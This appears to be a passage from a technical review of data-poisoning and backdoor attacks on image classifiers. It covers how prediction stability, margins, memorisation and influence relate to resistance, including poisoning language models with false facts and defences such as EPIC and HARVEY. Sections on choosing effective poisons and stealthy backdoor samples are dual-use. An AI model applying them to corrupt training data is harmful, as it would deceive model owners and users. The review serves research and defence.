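There are two reasons to doubt this. First, more poison narrowed the gap for dogs, from 40 percentage points at 0.1% to three points at 1%. Second, the success rate on the stable targets in the second set rose to 78% at a budget of 2%, then fell to 71% at 3%. A perfect attacker would never do worse with a larger budget, because it could leave the extra images unchanged. The plateau therefore probably reflects a weakness of gradient matching, or chance, since each figure comes from ten targets. A better attack might keep improving as the budget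 grows.

In the transfer-learning experiment, switching the attack from feature collision to bullseye polytope raised the success rate on the most stable targets from 1% to 50% with the same number of poison images.

### A different network and a harder dataset

Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with VGG-13, an older network design, and with TinyImageNet, a dataset of 100,000 training images in 200 classes. For TinyImageNet they used VGG-16 and a budget of 0.05%, or 50 poison images. In each case they chose targets with high, middle and low EPA and attacked them towards two wrong classes.

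| Dataset and attack | Wrong class | High EPA | Middle EPA | Low EPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, gradient matching | A | 9% | 97% | 100% |
| | B | 22% | 78% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, bullseye polytope | A | 0% | 3% | 69% |
| | B | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| TinyImageNet, gradient matching | A | 66% | 84% | 25% |
| | B | 78% | 94% | 53% |
| TinyImageNet, bullseye polytope | A | 72% | 63% | 34% |
| | B | 59% | 69% | 75% |

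On CIFAR-10, the pattern is even clearer with VGG-13 than with ResNet-18. Gradient matching usually worked on targets of moderate stability, while bullseye polytope worked only on the least stable ones. How stable a target must be to resist poisoning therefore depends on the strength of the attack.

On TinyImageNet, the least stable targets were the hardest to poison in three of the four comparisons, the opposite of the prediction. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting. TinyImageNet has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so the network never learns the classes well and its predictions during training are noisy. They add that TinyImageNet's classes are more diverse and harder to separate.

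Noise could explain why EPA predicts nothing, but not why the order would reverse. The number of classes may matter too. If a network's prediction for a CIFAR-10 image keeps switching, the attacker's class is one of only nine alternatives and has a fair chance of being among the classes predicted. With 200 classes, an image can have a low EPA because the prediction switches between five classes, none of which is the attacker's. The attack then still has to move the image a long way to reach the attacker's class.

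Both experiments were also small. The reported averages and standard deviations match groups of four targets, each attacked eight times. Four targets are too few to show that EPA fails on TinyImageNet in general, or that it works especially well with VGG-13. Xu and colleagues also calculated EPA on TinyImageNet from eight training runs instead of 100, which made it less precise.

### How far the weights have to move

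EPA gives each target a single score regardless of which wrong class the attacker wants, but the attack's success depends heavily on that class. For target birds, the average success rate was 60% for the hardest wrong class and 84% for the easiest. For ships, it ranged from 67% to 93%. Xu and colleagues therefore developed two further measures that take the wrong class into account and don't require running an attack.

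Poisoning changes the weights and leaves the target alone, so a natural kind of margin is the distance the weights must move before the target's class changes. Finding the shortest such move in millions of dimensions is impractical. Xu and colleagues instead move in a single direction, which is the one that most quickly lowers the loss on the target $x_t$ when it carries the wrong label $y_p$. If $w$ are the clean weights and $g$ is the gradient of that loss, the poisoning distance is

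$$\delta = \min\{m > 0 : \text{the network with weights } w - m\,g \text{ classifies } x_t \text{ as } y_p\}$$

The algorithm tries a step size of 1, doubles it if the target does not yet have the wrong class, and then repeatedly halves the range to find the step size to within 0.0001. Xu and colleagues averaged the result over eight clean networks.

Despite its name, $\delta$ is a multiplier. The weights move a distance of $\delta$ times the length of the gradient, which tends to be longer when the network gives the wrong class a low probability for the target. A very confident prediction might therefore have a modest $\delta$ even if the weights have to move far. The measure also ignores the other training samples. A single step on the target might damage the predictions on thousands of clean samples, and training on the full dataset would then move the weights back.

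### A lower bound on the budget

The other measure takes the clean data into account. It comes from *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, in which Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) asked how much poison an attacker needs to make training end at a particular set of weights. Their argument resembles the balance of pulls in a linear classifier.

1. Training can stop at a set of weights only if the pulls of all the samples cancel there. If $\varepsilon$ is the number of poison samples divided by the number of clean ones, the average clean gradient plus $\varepsilon$ times the average poison gradient must be zero.
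2. Consider only the last layer, with weights $W$, and let $G$ be the average clean gradient for that layer. The inner product $\langle W, G\rangle$ is the rate at which the clean loss would rise if all the last-layer weights grew in proportion. It is large when the network makes confident mistakes on clean data, since larger scores would make those mistakes costlier.
3. If this quantity is positive, the poison must supply an equal negative amount. But with the usual loss for $c$ classes, one poison sample can supply at most $\mathcal{W}\left(\frac{c-1}{e}\right)$, however the attacker designs it. Here $\mathcal{W}(z)$ is Lambert's function, the number $u$ for which $u e^u = z$.

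The attacker therefore needs at least

$$\varepsilon \ \ge\ \tau = \max\left\{\frac{\langle W, G\rangle}{\mathcal{W}\left(\frac{c-1}{e}\right)},\ 0\right\}$$

For ten classes, the denominator is about 1.10. If $\langle W, G\rangle$ is 0.0022 at the weights the attacker wants, then $\tau$ is 0.002, and the attacker needs at least 100 poison samples for 50,000 clean ones.

Xu and colleagues print the denominator as $\mathcal{W}(c - 1/e)$, which is about 1.72 for ten classes. This appears to be a misprint. Lu and colleagues say the bound for ten classes is about four times smaller than the one for two, which agrees with their own formula. If Xu and colleagues used the misprinted version in their calculations, all their values of $\tau$ for CIFAR-10 are too low by a factor of about 1.6, but the ranking of the targets would stay the same.

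The limit on what one poison sample can supply depends on the loss. Squared error has no limit, so an attacker who can use arbitrarily extreme samples can reach any weights with any amount of poison, however small. For logistic regression on a simple two-dimensional dataset, Lu and colleagues found that their attack reached weights with 0% accuracy only once the budget exceeded $\tau$, as the theory predicts.

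In a deep network the condition is necessary but may not be sufficient, so an attack with a budget above $\tau$ can still fail. More importantly, $\tau$ applies only to one exact set of weights, which Xu and colleagues find with the single gradient step. Many other sets of weights would also misclassify the target, and some may need less poison. A lower bound on the target's resistance would require the smallest $\tau$ over all sets of weights that misclassify it. For a single target, $\tau$ therefore indicates difficulty but does not prove how much poison the prediction withstands.

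In an availability attack, Lu and colleagues targeted weights for a ResNet-18 that lower its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 22 percentage points. With the two-class denominator, which they found more realistic, $\tau$ was 129%, so reaching those weights would require more poison than clean data. Yet poison amounting to 3% of the clean data lowered the accuracy by 14 points. The attack could not reach the intended weights, but it produced others that did much of the same damage.

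For single targets, the average values of $\tau$ on CIFAR-10 were between 0.04% and 0.34%, or roughly 20 to 170 images. These are far below the threshold for the availability attack, even after allowing for the different denominators. Changing one prediction conflicts with much less of the clean data than ruining a whole model does. Similarly, attacking a small group in a linear model causes less collateral damage.

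### How well do the two measures predict?

To test $\delta$ and $\tau$, Xu and colleagues took each class of targets and found the wrong classes with the lowest and highest average attack success rates. Both measures should be larger for the harder wrong class, the one with the lower success rate. The table shows five of the ten target classes, with the harder wrong class first in each pair.

| Target class | Attack success rate | Step size $\delta$ | Budget bound $\tau$ |
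|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 57%, 74% | 0.119, 0.105 | 0.24%, 0.19% |
| Bird | 60%, 84% | 0.114, 0.097 | 0.24%, 0.14% |
| Ship | 67%, 93% | 0.119, 0.085 | 0.34%, 0.23% |
| Dog | 91%, 98% | 0.115, 0.102 | 0.10%, 0.25% |
| Horse | 69%, 87% | 0.106, 0.137 | 0.08%, 0.12% |

Each measure ranked the two wrong classes correctly for eight of the ten target classes. The step size failed for cats and horses, and the budget bound failed for dogs and horses. Xu and colleagues point out that the two success rates for cats and dogs are close together and so hard to tell apart. This doesn't explain why both measures failed for horses, where the success rates differ by 18 points. Guessing would rank at least eight of ten pairs correctly about 5% of the time, so the evidence for each measure is suggestive but not strong.

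The values also vary a lot within each group. For planes and their hardest wrong class, $\tau$ averaged 0.24% with a standard deviation of 0.34%. The averages for the hardest and easiest classes differed by only 0.05 percentage points, so $\tau$ is of little use for a single plane.

For individual images, Xu and colleagues compared the nine wrong classes in pairs, which gave 36,000 pairs for 1,000 images. They grouped the pairs by how much the success rates differed and averaged the difference in $\delta$ within each group. These averages generally moved in the expected direction. But they hide the variation between pairs, and the paper doesn't report how often $\delta$ correctly predicts which of two classes is harder for a single image.

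The measures $\delta$ and $\tau$ are more useful in combination with EPA. Among targets with very high EPA, or among those with very low EPA, EPA can hardly distinguish the targets that are easy to poison from those that are hard to poison. When Xu and colleagues split each of these groups into ten parts by $\delta$ or $\tau$ instead of EPA, the average attack success rates covered a much wider range. This suggests that two equally stable targets can differ in resistance because some wrong classes are easier to induce than others, a difference that can't be detected from correct predictions alone.

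Both $\delta$ and $\tau$ are also quick to compute once a clean network has been trained. Computing $\delta$ for all nine wrong classes took 1.3 seconds per target, and computing $\tau$ took about 30 seconds. Training a network from scratch for a gradient-matching experiment took up to 1 hour and 40 minutes. EPA takes a lot of compute to set up because it needs many clean training runs, but the same runs give a score for every test image.

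### Does the pattern appear elsewhere?

So far, the evidence on stability in deep networks comes from only one research group and mostly from one dataset of small photographs. Gupta and colleagues also estimate resistance for each test sample, but they study linear classifiers and flipped labels. None of the deep-network experiments measures a target's distance to the decision boundary in input space, so they cannot show whether distance would predict resistance as well as stability does.

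Xu and colleagues also briefly tested poisoning on image generators. In this attack, the model learns to imitate the style of a copyrighted picture from a disguised training image that looks like something else. The attack worked for a detailed townscape in the style of *The Starry Night* but failed for a picture in the same style with a much simpler layout. Targets seem to differ in difficulty here too, but two pictures are little evidence about the cause, and the experiment had no equivalent of EPA.

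For language models, the natural target for poisoning is a question with a known answer, and its margin is how strongly the model prefers the true answer to a false one. Nobody has yet tested whether the stability of a clean model's answer predicts how much poisoned data it takes to change that answer, though two studies come close.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 facts, some containing the true answer and others a plausible false one. When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% this rose to 27–33%, and at 90% or more it was above 55%. These shares of false texts are far higher than the poisoning budgets in the image experiments, but they are percentages of the texts about the attacked facts, not of all the data the models had learned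 from.

Churina and colleagues ranked the questions by their resistance to poisoning in nine set-ups with different model sizes, learning rates and shares of false texts. Largely the same few questions were the most and the least resistant each time. Differences in resistance seem to carry over between models of the same family, as one would expect if they depend more on the question and the data than on random variation in training.

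Surprisingly, concrete facts that appear often in ordinary text shifted more than specialised ones. If models' answers are most stable for common facts, this counts against the idea that stable answers are harder to poison. But the ranking depends on the models' preferences after poisoning, and the study does not compare these with how stable the same answers were beforehand. The false answers also varied in plausibility. One of the most vulnerable questions asks what hockey players hit back and forth, and its false answer is "ball" instead of "puck". As with the images, the choice of wrong answer may matter as much as the stability of the right one.

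*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) trained language models on false statements about capital cities, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. After training on 500 false statements per country, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters still assigned a higher probability to the true capital in 15 of 33 combinations of country and training run. The 15 answers that did not change had a slightly wider average margin before this training than the 18 that did, at 18.4 against 16.4 nats per token. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a gap of one nat means that one answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

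This difference is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but it is small compared with the change that poisoning caused. Both groups ended up near a tie, with the survivors 0.15 nats on the true side and the others 0.30 nats on the false side. Tian and Rizoiu also made this comparison only after seeing the results, and were not trying to predict which facts would survive. With 1,000 false statements per country, every answer in this model changed.

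## Does a high margin mean the same for a sample the network was trained on?

A high margin on a test image must come from what the network learned from other images, but a high margin on a training image can also come from fitting that image's own label. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, note that standard training usually reaches 95–100% accuracy on the training set and that networks usually fit obvious outliers and mislabelled images too. Zhao and colleagues report in their survey that deep networks can even fit completely random training labels.

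A trained network can classify a training image of a plane with a high margin because it trained on hundreds of similar planes, or because it memorised that image's label. The final margin can be the same in both cases. A better measure is the margin the image would have if the network had been trained without it.

### How much of the margin comes from the sample's own label?

Kernel regression gives an exact answer. Let $L$ be the output at a training sample when the model trains on all the other samples, and let $y$ be the sample's own label, +1 or −1. When the model trains on the sample as well, its output there is

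$$f = (1-h)\,L + h\,y$$

where $h$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the sample's own label. To see why, imagine that the sample's label were exactly $L$. Adding it would change nothing, because the model would already fit it perfectly, so the output would stay at $L$. The output also changes in proportion to the label, at a rate $h$ that doesn't depend on any labels. For a label $y$ it is therefore $L + h(y - L)$, which is the formula above. The weight $h$ is small for a sample with many close neighbours. It is near 1 for an isolated sample if the penalty on large weights is weak.

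Suppose positive outputs mean "plane" and negative ones mean "bird".

| Training sample | Output without the sample ($L$) | Weight of its own label ($h$) | Output after training | Output if its label is flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical plane | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Unusual plane | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.91 | −0.89 |
| Bird mislabelled as a plane | −0.8 | 0.95 | 0.91 | −0.99 |

All three samples have the same margin after training. Flipping the typical plane's label doesn't change its predicted class, because its neighbours together influence the output more than its own label does. Flipping the label of the unusual plane or the mislabelled bird changes the predicted class to bird, which is correct only for the mislabelled bird. Before the flip, only the left-out output $L$ distinguishes the three samples.

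The ranking of the two planes reverses if the attacker flips every label except the sample's own. $L$ changes sign, so the typical plane's output falls to −0.71, while the unusual plane's output falls only to 0.89 because the network has memorised its label. A new photograph of an equally unusual plane would have no label of its own in the training set, so the left-out margin is the better guide to how well unseen images of the same kind resist poisoning.

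A relabelled sample can be misclassified even when its left-out margin is large. It keeps its original class only if $L$ is greater than $h/(1-h)$, which is 1 when $h$ is one half and grows without limit as $h$ approaches 1. A large network that trains until it fits every label behaves much like a model with $h$ near 1. It can learn the wrong label of a typical plane as an isolated exception and still classify similar planes correctly.

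### Measuring memorisation

Feldman and Zhang define memorisation of a training sample as the drop in accuracy on that sample when training leaves it out:

$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i) - P(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i)$$

If networks that trained on an image always classify it correctly, and networks that never saw it do so 20% of the time, the score is 0.8. The first probability is nearly always close to 1, so the score is roughly 1 minus the left-out accuracy. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) criticises the score for this, arguing that it really measures generalisation from the other samples, and proposes measuring how well a network learns random labels instead. For poisoning, though, support from the other samples is what matters. Left-out accuracy is the closest equivalent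 of EPA for a training sample, though it uses only finished networks rather than every epoch.

Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100, and 2,000 on subsets of ImageNet. Each image was missing from about 30% of the subsets, so they could use the same networks to score every image. Training separate networks without each of 50,000 images would have taken millions of runs. The scores are probably a little too high, because the networks trained without an image were also trained without 30% of its neighbours.

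About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a score of at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 images scored above 0.25. The highest-scoring images were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones, so the score alone is not enough to distinguish an image of a rare plane from a mislabelled image.

Networks need to memorise less on easier datasets. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) reports average memorisation scores of 0.01 for MNIST, 0.08 for photographs of house numbers and 0.23 for CIFAR-10. It also shows that an attacker can inflate these scores with crafted samples, so a defender cannot fully trust scores computed on data that may already contain poison.

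The effect of training on a sample also depends on the network's architecture. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) corrupted 10% of the labels and measured how much training on each corrupted sample affected the network's prediction for it. The effect was consistently large in networks with batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the features during training. It varied much more between samples in networks without this step.

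As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze its features and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Just 38 images then scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. They conclude that most memorisation happens in the features. A left-out margin from retraining only the last layer is misleading because the frozen features already contain information about the omitted image.

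Memorised training images can also determine the predictions on test images. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100 in which a memorised training image raised the accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which depended that strongly on only one training image. When Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%. An attacker who could relabel the right image might need very little poison to change one of these predictions. In the strongest pairs, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or from the same series of photographs.

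### How many training images does a prediction depend on?

Most predictions depend on more than one training image. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, measured how many by training 300,000 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For each target, they recorded the output margin in every network and fitted a linear formula to predict it:

$$\text{margin} \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{training subset}} \theta_j$$

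The weight $\theta_j$ estimates how much including training image $j$ raises the target's margin. When the target was itself a training image, Ilyas and colleagues used only the networks trained without it, so the formula predicts the target's margin when it is left out of training. For test images, the correlation between predicted and actual average margins was above 0.99 when networks were trained on new random subsets.

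The weights can also help identify which training images to remove to change a prediction. For each of 300 random test images, Ilyas and colleagues removed the training images with the largest weights, retrained 20 networks and checked whether the test image's average margin had fallen below zero. They repeated this with 10 to 1,280 images removed, estimated how many removals would bring the margin to zero and added 20% to be safe. Retraining confirmed that this number was enough for 92% of the test images.

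For half of the targets, removing 200 or 250 images (the paper gives both figures), about 0.4–0.5% of the training set, was enough to change the prediction. For a fifth of the targets, removing fewer than 40 was enough. These figures are upper bounds on the number of images that must be removed. The best of the other ranking methods tested had to remove more than 600 images to change a fifth of the predictions.

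The margin helps to predict the number of removals only when combined with the weights. The number of a target's largest weights that must be summed to exceed its average margin correlates highly with the estimates from retraining. As with label flips in wide networks, a prediction is easier to change when a few images provide most of its support.

Newer methods need far fewer training runs. *MAGIC* (2025) predicts how one specific model would have behaved with different training data. For a language model with two billion parameters, its predictions correlated at 0.97 with the actual test losses after removing random 1% subsets of the fine-tuning data. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, proves that if training satisfies a stability condition, such predictions can be made as accurate as desired by using more computation. So far, only small experiments support the condition.

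Finding the smallest set of training samples that changes a prediction is harder than predicting the effect of a random set. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that ranking samples by their individual scores ignores how they interact, for example when two are near-duplicates.

### Removing samples is weaker than relabelling them

Yang and colleagues searched for sets of training texts whose removal would change a text classifier's prediction, and found that these sets were only partly related to the classifier's confidence. Their method estimates how far removing each training text would shift the predicted probability, then adds up the largest shifts until the class should change. With word counts as features, it found a set for 78% of film reviews but only 12% of graded essays. The average set for film reviews contained 151 of the 6,920 training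 reviews, but this average leaves out the predictions for which the search failed, which may be the most resistant ones.

*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) adapted the method to relabelling and compared the two directly. Ilyas and colleagues also tested relabelling, by changing the labels of the images with the largest weights to the target's most likely wrong class.

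| Data | Samples removed | Samples relabelled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (median) | 200–250 | 35 | 6–7 |
| Loan defaults (average) | 440 | 67 | 6.6 |
| Film reviews (average) | 637 | 139 | 4.6 |
| Hate speech (average) | 412 | 49 | 8.3 |

The ratios for text and loans are rough. When Yang, Xu and Yu retrained on the relabelled data, the prediction changed in only 72–87% of the cases where their method had found a set of samples to relabel, so the number that need relabelling may be higher than reported. The removal figure for film reviews is also several times the 151 from the earlier study on the same collection of reviews.

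In a simple sum of contributions, flipping a label has twice the effect of removing the sample, so an attacker who flips labels needs samples with only half the total contribution. This can take fewer than half as many samples, because the attacker starts with the most influential ones. If the contributions shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ down the ranking, the total from the first $k$ samples grows like $\sqrt{k}$, and half the total takes a quarter of the samples, which would give a ratio of 4 removals to each flip. The higher ratios suggest that consistently wrong labels also teach the model something new, which is how Ilyas and colleagues explain the difference.

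A removal set contains the clean samples a prediction depends on. An attacker who adds or relabels samples can succeed even when the prediction has strong support from clean samples, if the false signal is strong enough. None of these studies tested whether targets with small removal sets can also be attacked with less clean-label poison.

Confidence is also an imperfect guide to how many training samples must be relabelled to change a prediction. Yang, Xu and Yu found a high correlation on some datasets, but on hate speech, relabelling a few texts was enough to change some very confident predictions. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (Kim, Mitchell and Wang, 2026) reports something similar for small neural networks. Kim and colleagues ranked training samples by their estimated influence on a target and by how similarly the sample and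 target activated the network's neurons. They then flipped the labels of the top-ranked samples and retrained the network. Across more than 1,100 test cases from seven datasets, they found small sets of labels that changed the prediction when flipped, both for targets near the decision boundary and for targets far from it.

A network can lose resistance to poisoning while its test accuracy barely changes. When Yang, Xu and Yu mislabelled a growing share of the training set at random, accuracy on clean test data stayed almost the same until the share passed 30%. By then, the number of further labels they had to change to alter a prediction had already clearly dropped.

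### Samples that the network never forgets

A single training run gives some information about which training samples have weak support, and it takes far less computation than training thousands of networks. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted forgetting events, in which a network classifies a training sample correctly and then gets it wrong the next time it comes up in training. Unlike EPA, this count ignores mistakes made before the network first learns the sample.

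In five training runs, the networks never forgot 31% of CIFAR-10's training images once they had learned them. On MNIST the share was 92%. The number of times the networks forgot each image had an average correlation of 0.89 between runs. The images they never forgot tended to be typical ones, such as a plane against a clear sky.

Toneva and colleagues then mislabelled 20% of CIFAR-10 at random. The mislabelled images were among the most often forgotten, and none was unforgettable. A network may forget a wrong label many times during training and still fit it by the end, so forgetting events can reveal weak support that the final margin does not show.

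The more often the networks forgot an image, the wider the margin by which they got it wrong when they forgot it, with a rank correlation of −0.74. This correlation covers only the moments when an image was misclassified, so it doesn't show that unforgettable images have the widest final margins.

Many of the unforgettable images seem unnecessary for training. Toneva and colleagues removed the 30% of CIFAR-10 images with the fewest forgetting events, retrained, and got about the same test accuracy. They compare the often-forgotten images to the support vectors of a support vector machine, the only training points that determine its decision boundary.

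Later results are less clear. *Efficient Training of Spiking Neural Networks by Spike-aware Data Pruning* (2025) tested the same method, which keeps only the hardest images, on spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. With 30% of CIFAR-10 removed, accuracy was 95.1%, compared with 95.0% when images were removed at random. With 70% of CIFAR-100 removed, the method did worse than random removal, with 67.9% accuracy compared with 76.0%.

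Forgetting depends on the network as well as the sample. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, fine-tuned pretrained networks on retinal scans and bird photographs. How quickly a network forgot each image had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.59 between runs of the same architecture. On the retinal scans, the correlation was lower between two different architectures (0.30) than between two runs of the same one (0.45 and 0.59).

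Removing unforgettable images might make a network easier to poison even when it doesn't reduce accuracy. Toneva and colleagues measured accuracy only on clean data, where a few remaining neighbours may be enough to keep the boundary in place. If an attacker adds poison, the removed images can't help outweigh it. Talwar's guarantee for linear classifiers likewise covers less poison when there are fewer clean neighbours.

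## Which training samples do the most harm when they are altered?

A network often performs just as well without its best-classified training images, but altering them can still do harm because they stay in the training set, where the network can learn something false from them. The harm depends on how strongly the altered sample pulls on the weights, and in which direction. The sample's margin before the attack helps predict the strength of that pull when an attacker flips the label, but is a much poorer guide when the attacker changes the image and keeps the label.

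### How a flipped label pulls on the weights

In training, each sample moves the weights in proportion to the gradient of its loss. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the sample's label $y$. Its gradient with respect to the score of class $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_i} = p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = y]$$

where $p_i$ is the network's confidence in class $i$ and the last term is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all others. A sample whose label already has a confidence near 100% has almost no gradient, so it hardly moves the weights.

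Suppose an attacker relabels two photographs of planes as birds, one with a wide margin and one on the boundary between the two classes.

| Photograph | Confidence in plane, bird | Loss before and after the flip | Gradient on the plane score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide margin | 98%, 1.8% | 0.02, 4.0 | −0.02, +0.98 |
| On the boundary | 50%, 50% | 0.69, 0.69 | −0.50, +0.50 |

The flip changes the gradient by exactly 1 in both rows, so its initial effect is the same whatever the margin. A small shift of the boundary is enough to fit the wrong label of the borderline photograph, and the photograph's influence on training then fades. The wide-margin photograph continues to influence training until the network has reversed a large gap between the scores. This reversal reduces accuracy on other planes if the network moves the boundary, but much less if it memorises the photograph.

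Flipping the label of the wide-margin photograph is also easier to notice. In a network trained on clean data, the flip raises that photograph's loss about 200-fold, whereas flipping the label of the borderline photograph does not change its loss.

A strong pull does harm only if it points in a harmful direction. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, take this into account. Wei, He and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Based Fair Selection for Sample-Discriminative Backdoor Attacks*, use them to estimate how a training sample $z_i$ affects the loss on a test sample $z_j$:

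$$\phi_{ij} = -\nabla\ell(z_j)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(z_i)$$

Here $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which measure how quickly that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. A training sample has no influence if its gradient is zero, or if its gradient is large but moves the weights in a direction that doesn't affect the result on the test sample.

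### Few poison samples do the work

Clean-label attacks rely on this direction, and gradient matching creates poisons whose gradient resembles the target's gradient under the wrong label. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) searched sets of 500 poison images for CIFAR-10 to find the smallest subset responsible for each attack's success. They call the poisons in this subset effective because the attack works with them alone and fails without them.

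Only 8% of the poison images, or about 40 of the 500, were effective when the network was trained from scratch, compared with about 90% when only the last layer was trained. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman attribute the difference to the number of gradient components the attacker has to match. The gradient of a whole network has millions of components, far more than that of a last layer, so small changes to an image can rarely bring its gradient close enough to the target's.

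They also suggest why some images work and others don't. Small changes to an image barely affect its gradient if the loss around the image is smooth, but can turn the gradient towards the target's if there are sharp regions nearby. An image's margin might be related to this sharpness, but the paper compares only the confidence and loss of poison images during training, after the attacker has altered them.

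Confidence and loss were poor ways to find the effective poisons. At different points in training, these images lay among their own class, among the target's class, or on the boundary between the two. Dropping the images with the lowest confidence or highest loss removed many clean images and still missed many effective poisons.

Effective poisons develop distinctive gradients during training. Each poison's gradient is initially similar to those of its own class, then moves towards the target's. Because the poisons start from different images, their gradients take different paths, and after a few epochs they resemble neither the gradients of their class nor one another. If the attack works as intended, this isolation must be temporary, since gradients that all matched the target's would also match each other.

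### Removing isolated samples

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman built a defence called EPIC on this finding. It works in four steps:

1. Train normally for 10 to 30 epochs.
2. In each class, pick representative images, 10–30% of the data in total, so that every image has a gradient close to that of some representative.
3. Assign each image to its nearest representative, and discard any representative that no other image joins.
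4. Continue training on the remaining images, and repeat the selection every few epochs.

| Attack | Training | Attack success without and with EPIC | Test accuracy without and with EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 45%, 1% | 95.0%, 90.3% |
| Bullseye polytope | Last layer only | 86%, 1% | 94.7%, 94.8% |
| Feature collision | Last layer only | 40%, 0% | 94.7%, 94.8% |
| Bullseye polytope | All layers, from a trained network | 80%, 0% | 92.2%, 92.4% |
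| Sleeper Agent (hidden trigger) | From scratch | 79%, 12% | 94.4%, 88.3% |

EPIC does not reduce accuracy when training starts from a good network, but it almost doubles the error rate when training starts from scratch, from 5% to nearly 10%. It probably also discards clean images that are unusual enough to have isolated gradients, and these images help the network classify similar test images. When only 10% of the images were used as representatives, accuracy under the gradient matching attack was 92.5%, and the attack still succeeded only 2.3% of the time.

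Other defences had similar or worse trade-offs. Differentially private training, which limits each sample's effect on the weights, cut gradient matching's success rate to 2% but left accuracy at only 81%. A method that trains the network on freshly made poison did about as well as EPIC in a shorter 40-epoch test, but took roughly six times as long. None of these tests included an attacker who knows about EPIC and tries to give the poisons similar gradients. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman argue that this would take a lot of computation and might weaken the attack.

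### Strong poison is easier to notice

Researchers studying hidden-trigger (backdoor) attacks have considered what the samples were like before the attacker altered them, but their findings seem to conflict. Wei and colleagues found that typical samples, those with the most distinctive features of their class, contribute most to the attack's success. They demonstrated this using influence estimates for a small network on artificial data. He, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, found that altered samples near the decision boundary disturb the model least and are the hardest to detect.

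Wei and colleagues measure how much a sample helps the network learn the trigger, while He and colleagues measure how far the altered sample stands out from the class the attacker assigned it. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues found that the closer an image was to the centre of its original class, the farther its altered version was from the attacker's class in the poisoned network. Most randomly chosen images start near the centre of their class, so their altered versions formed a separate cluster that an outlier detector could find.

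The gradient argument suggests that both findings can be true. If an attacker adds a trigger to a typical plane and labels it a bird, almost everything else in the image is evidence against the label. The loss is therefore large, and the easiest way for the network to reduce it is to rely on the trigger. A plane that already looks somewhat like a bird produces a smaller loss, so the network learns less about the trigger from it, but the altered image also stands out less.

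The evidence on attack strength is mixed, however. Both papers cite earlier work that favoured samples the network often forgets during training, which tend to be unusual rather than typical. For hidden triggers, a wide margin before tampering therefore predicts how visible the tampering is more reliably than how much harm it does.

### Poison can have a wide margin after training

A defender usually sees the training data only after the attack. The finished network can classify poison samples with a wide margin, so a wide margin alone is not enough reason to trust a sample.

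Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, put a small red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and gave them all the same label. They trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. For each poisoned image, they measured the margin of that label only in networks that had not trained on the image. This margin rose steadily with the number of other poisoned images in the training set, while the margins of clean images stayed the same.

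Leaving a sample out of training can expose a lone mislabelled image, but not one of several poison images that share a trigger, because the others still support its label. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) proves for a simple model that learning new features makes it easier for an attacker to give triggered inputs a wide margin than in a linear model.

Networks also tend to learn strong triggers early, because a trigger is the same simple pattern in many images, whereas planes vary. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes a family of defences that use this tendency. They treat a low loss early in training, which means the network already classifies the sample confidently, as a sign of poison.

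*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) takes this idea furthest with a method called HARVEY. It uses the loss $C(1 - p_y)$, where $C$ is a constant and $p_y$ is the network's confidence in the label that came with the sample. After ordinary training, some clean images have losses as low as those of poisoned images, so a single cut-off would not separate them. HARVEY therefore trains a reference network on the suspicious half of the data and makes it unlearn the rest. After several rounds, this network is good at recognising the trigger and bad at nearly everything else. HARVEY then flags every image with a loss below $C/2$ (confidence above 50%) and uses an earlier version of the reference network to recover some of the clean images flagged by mistake.

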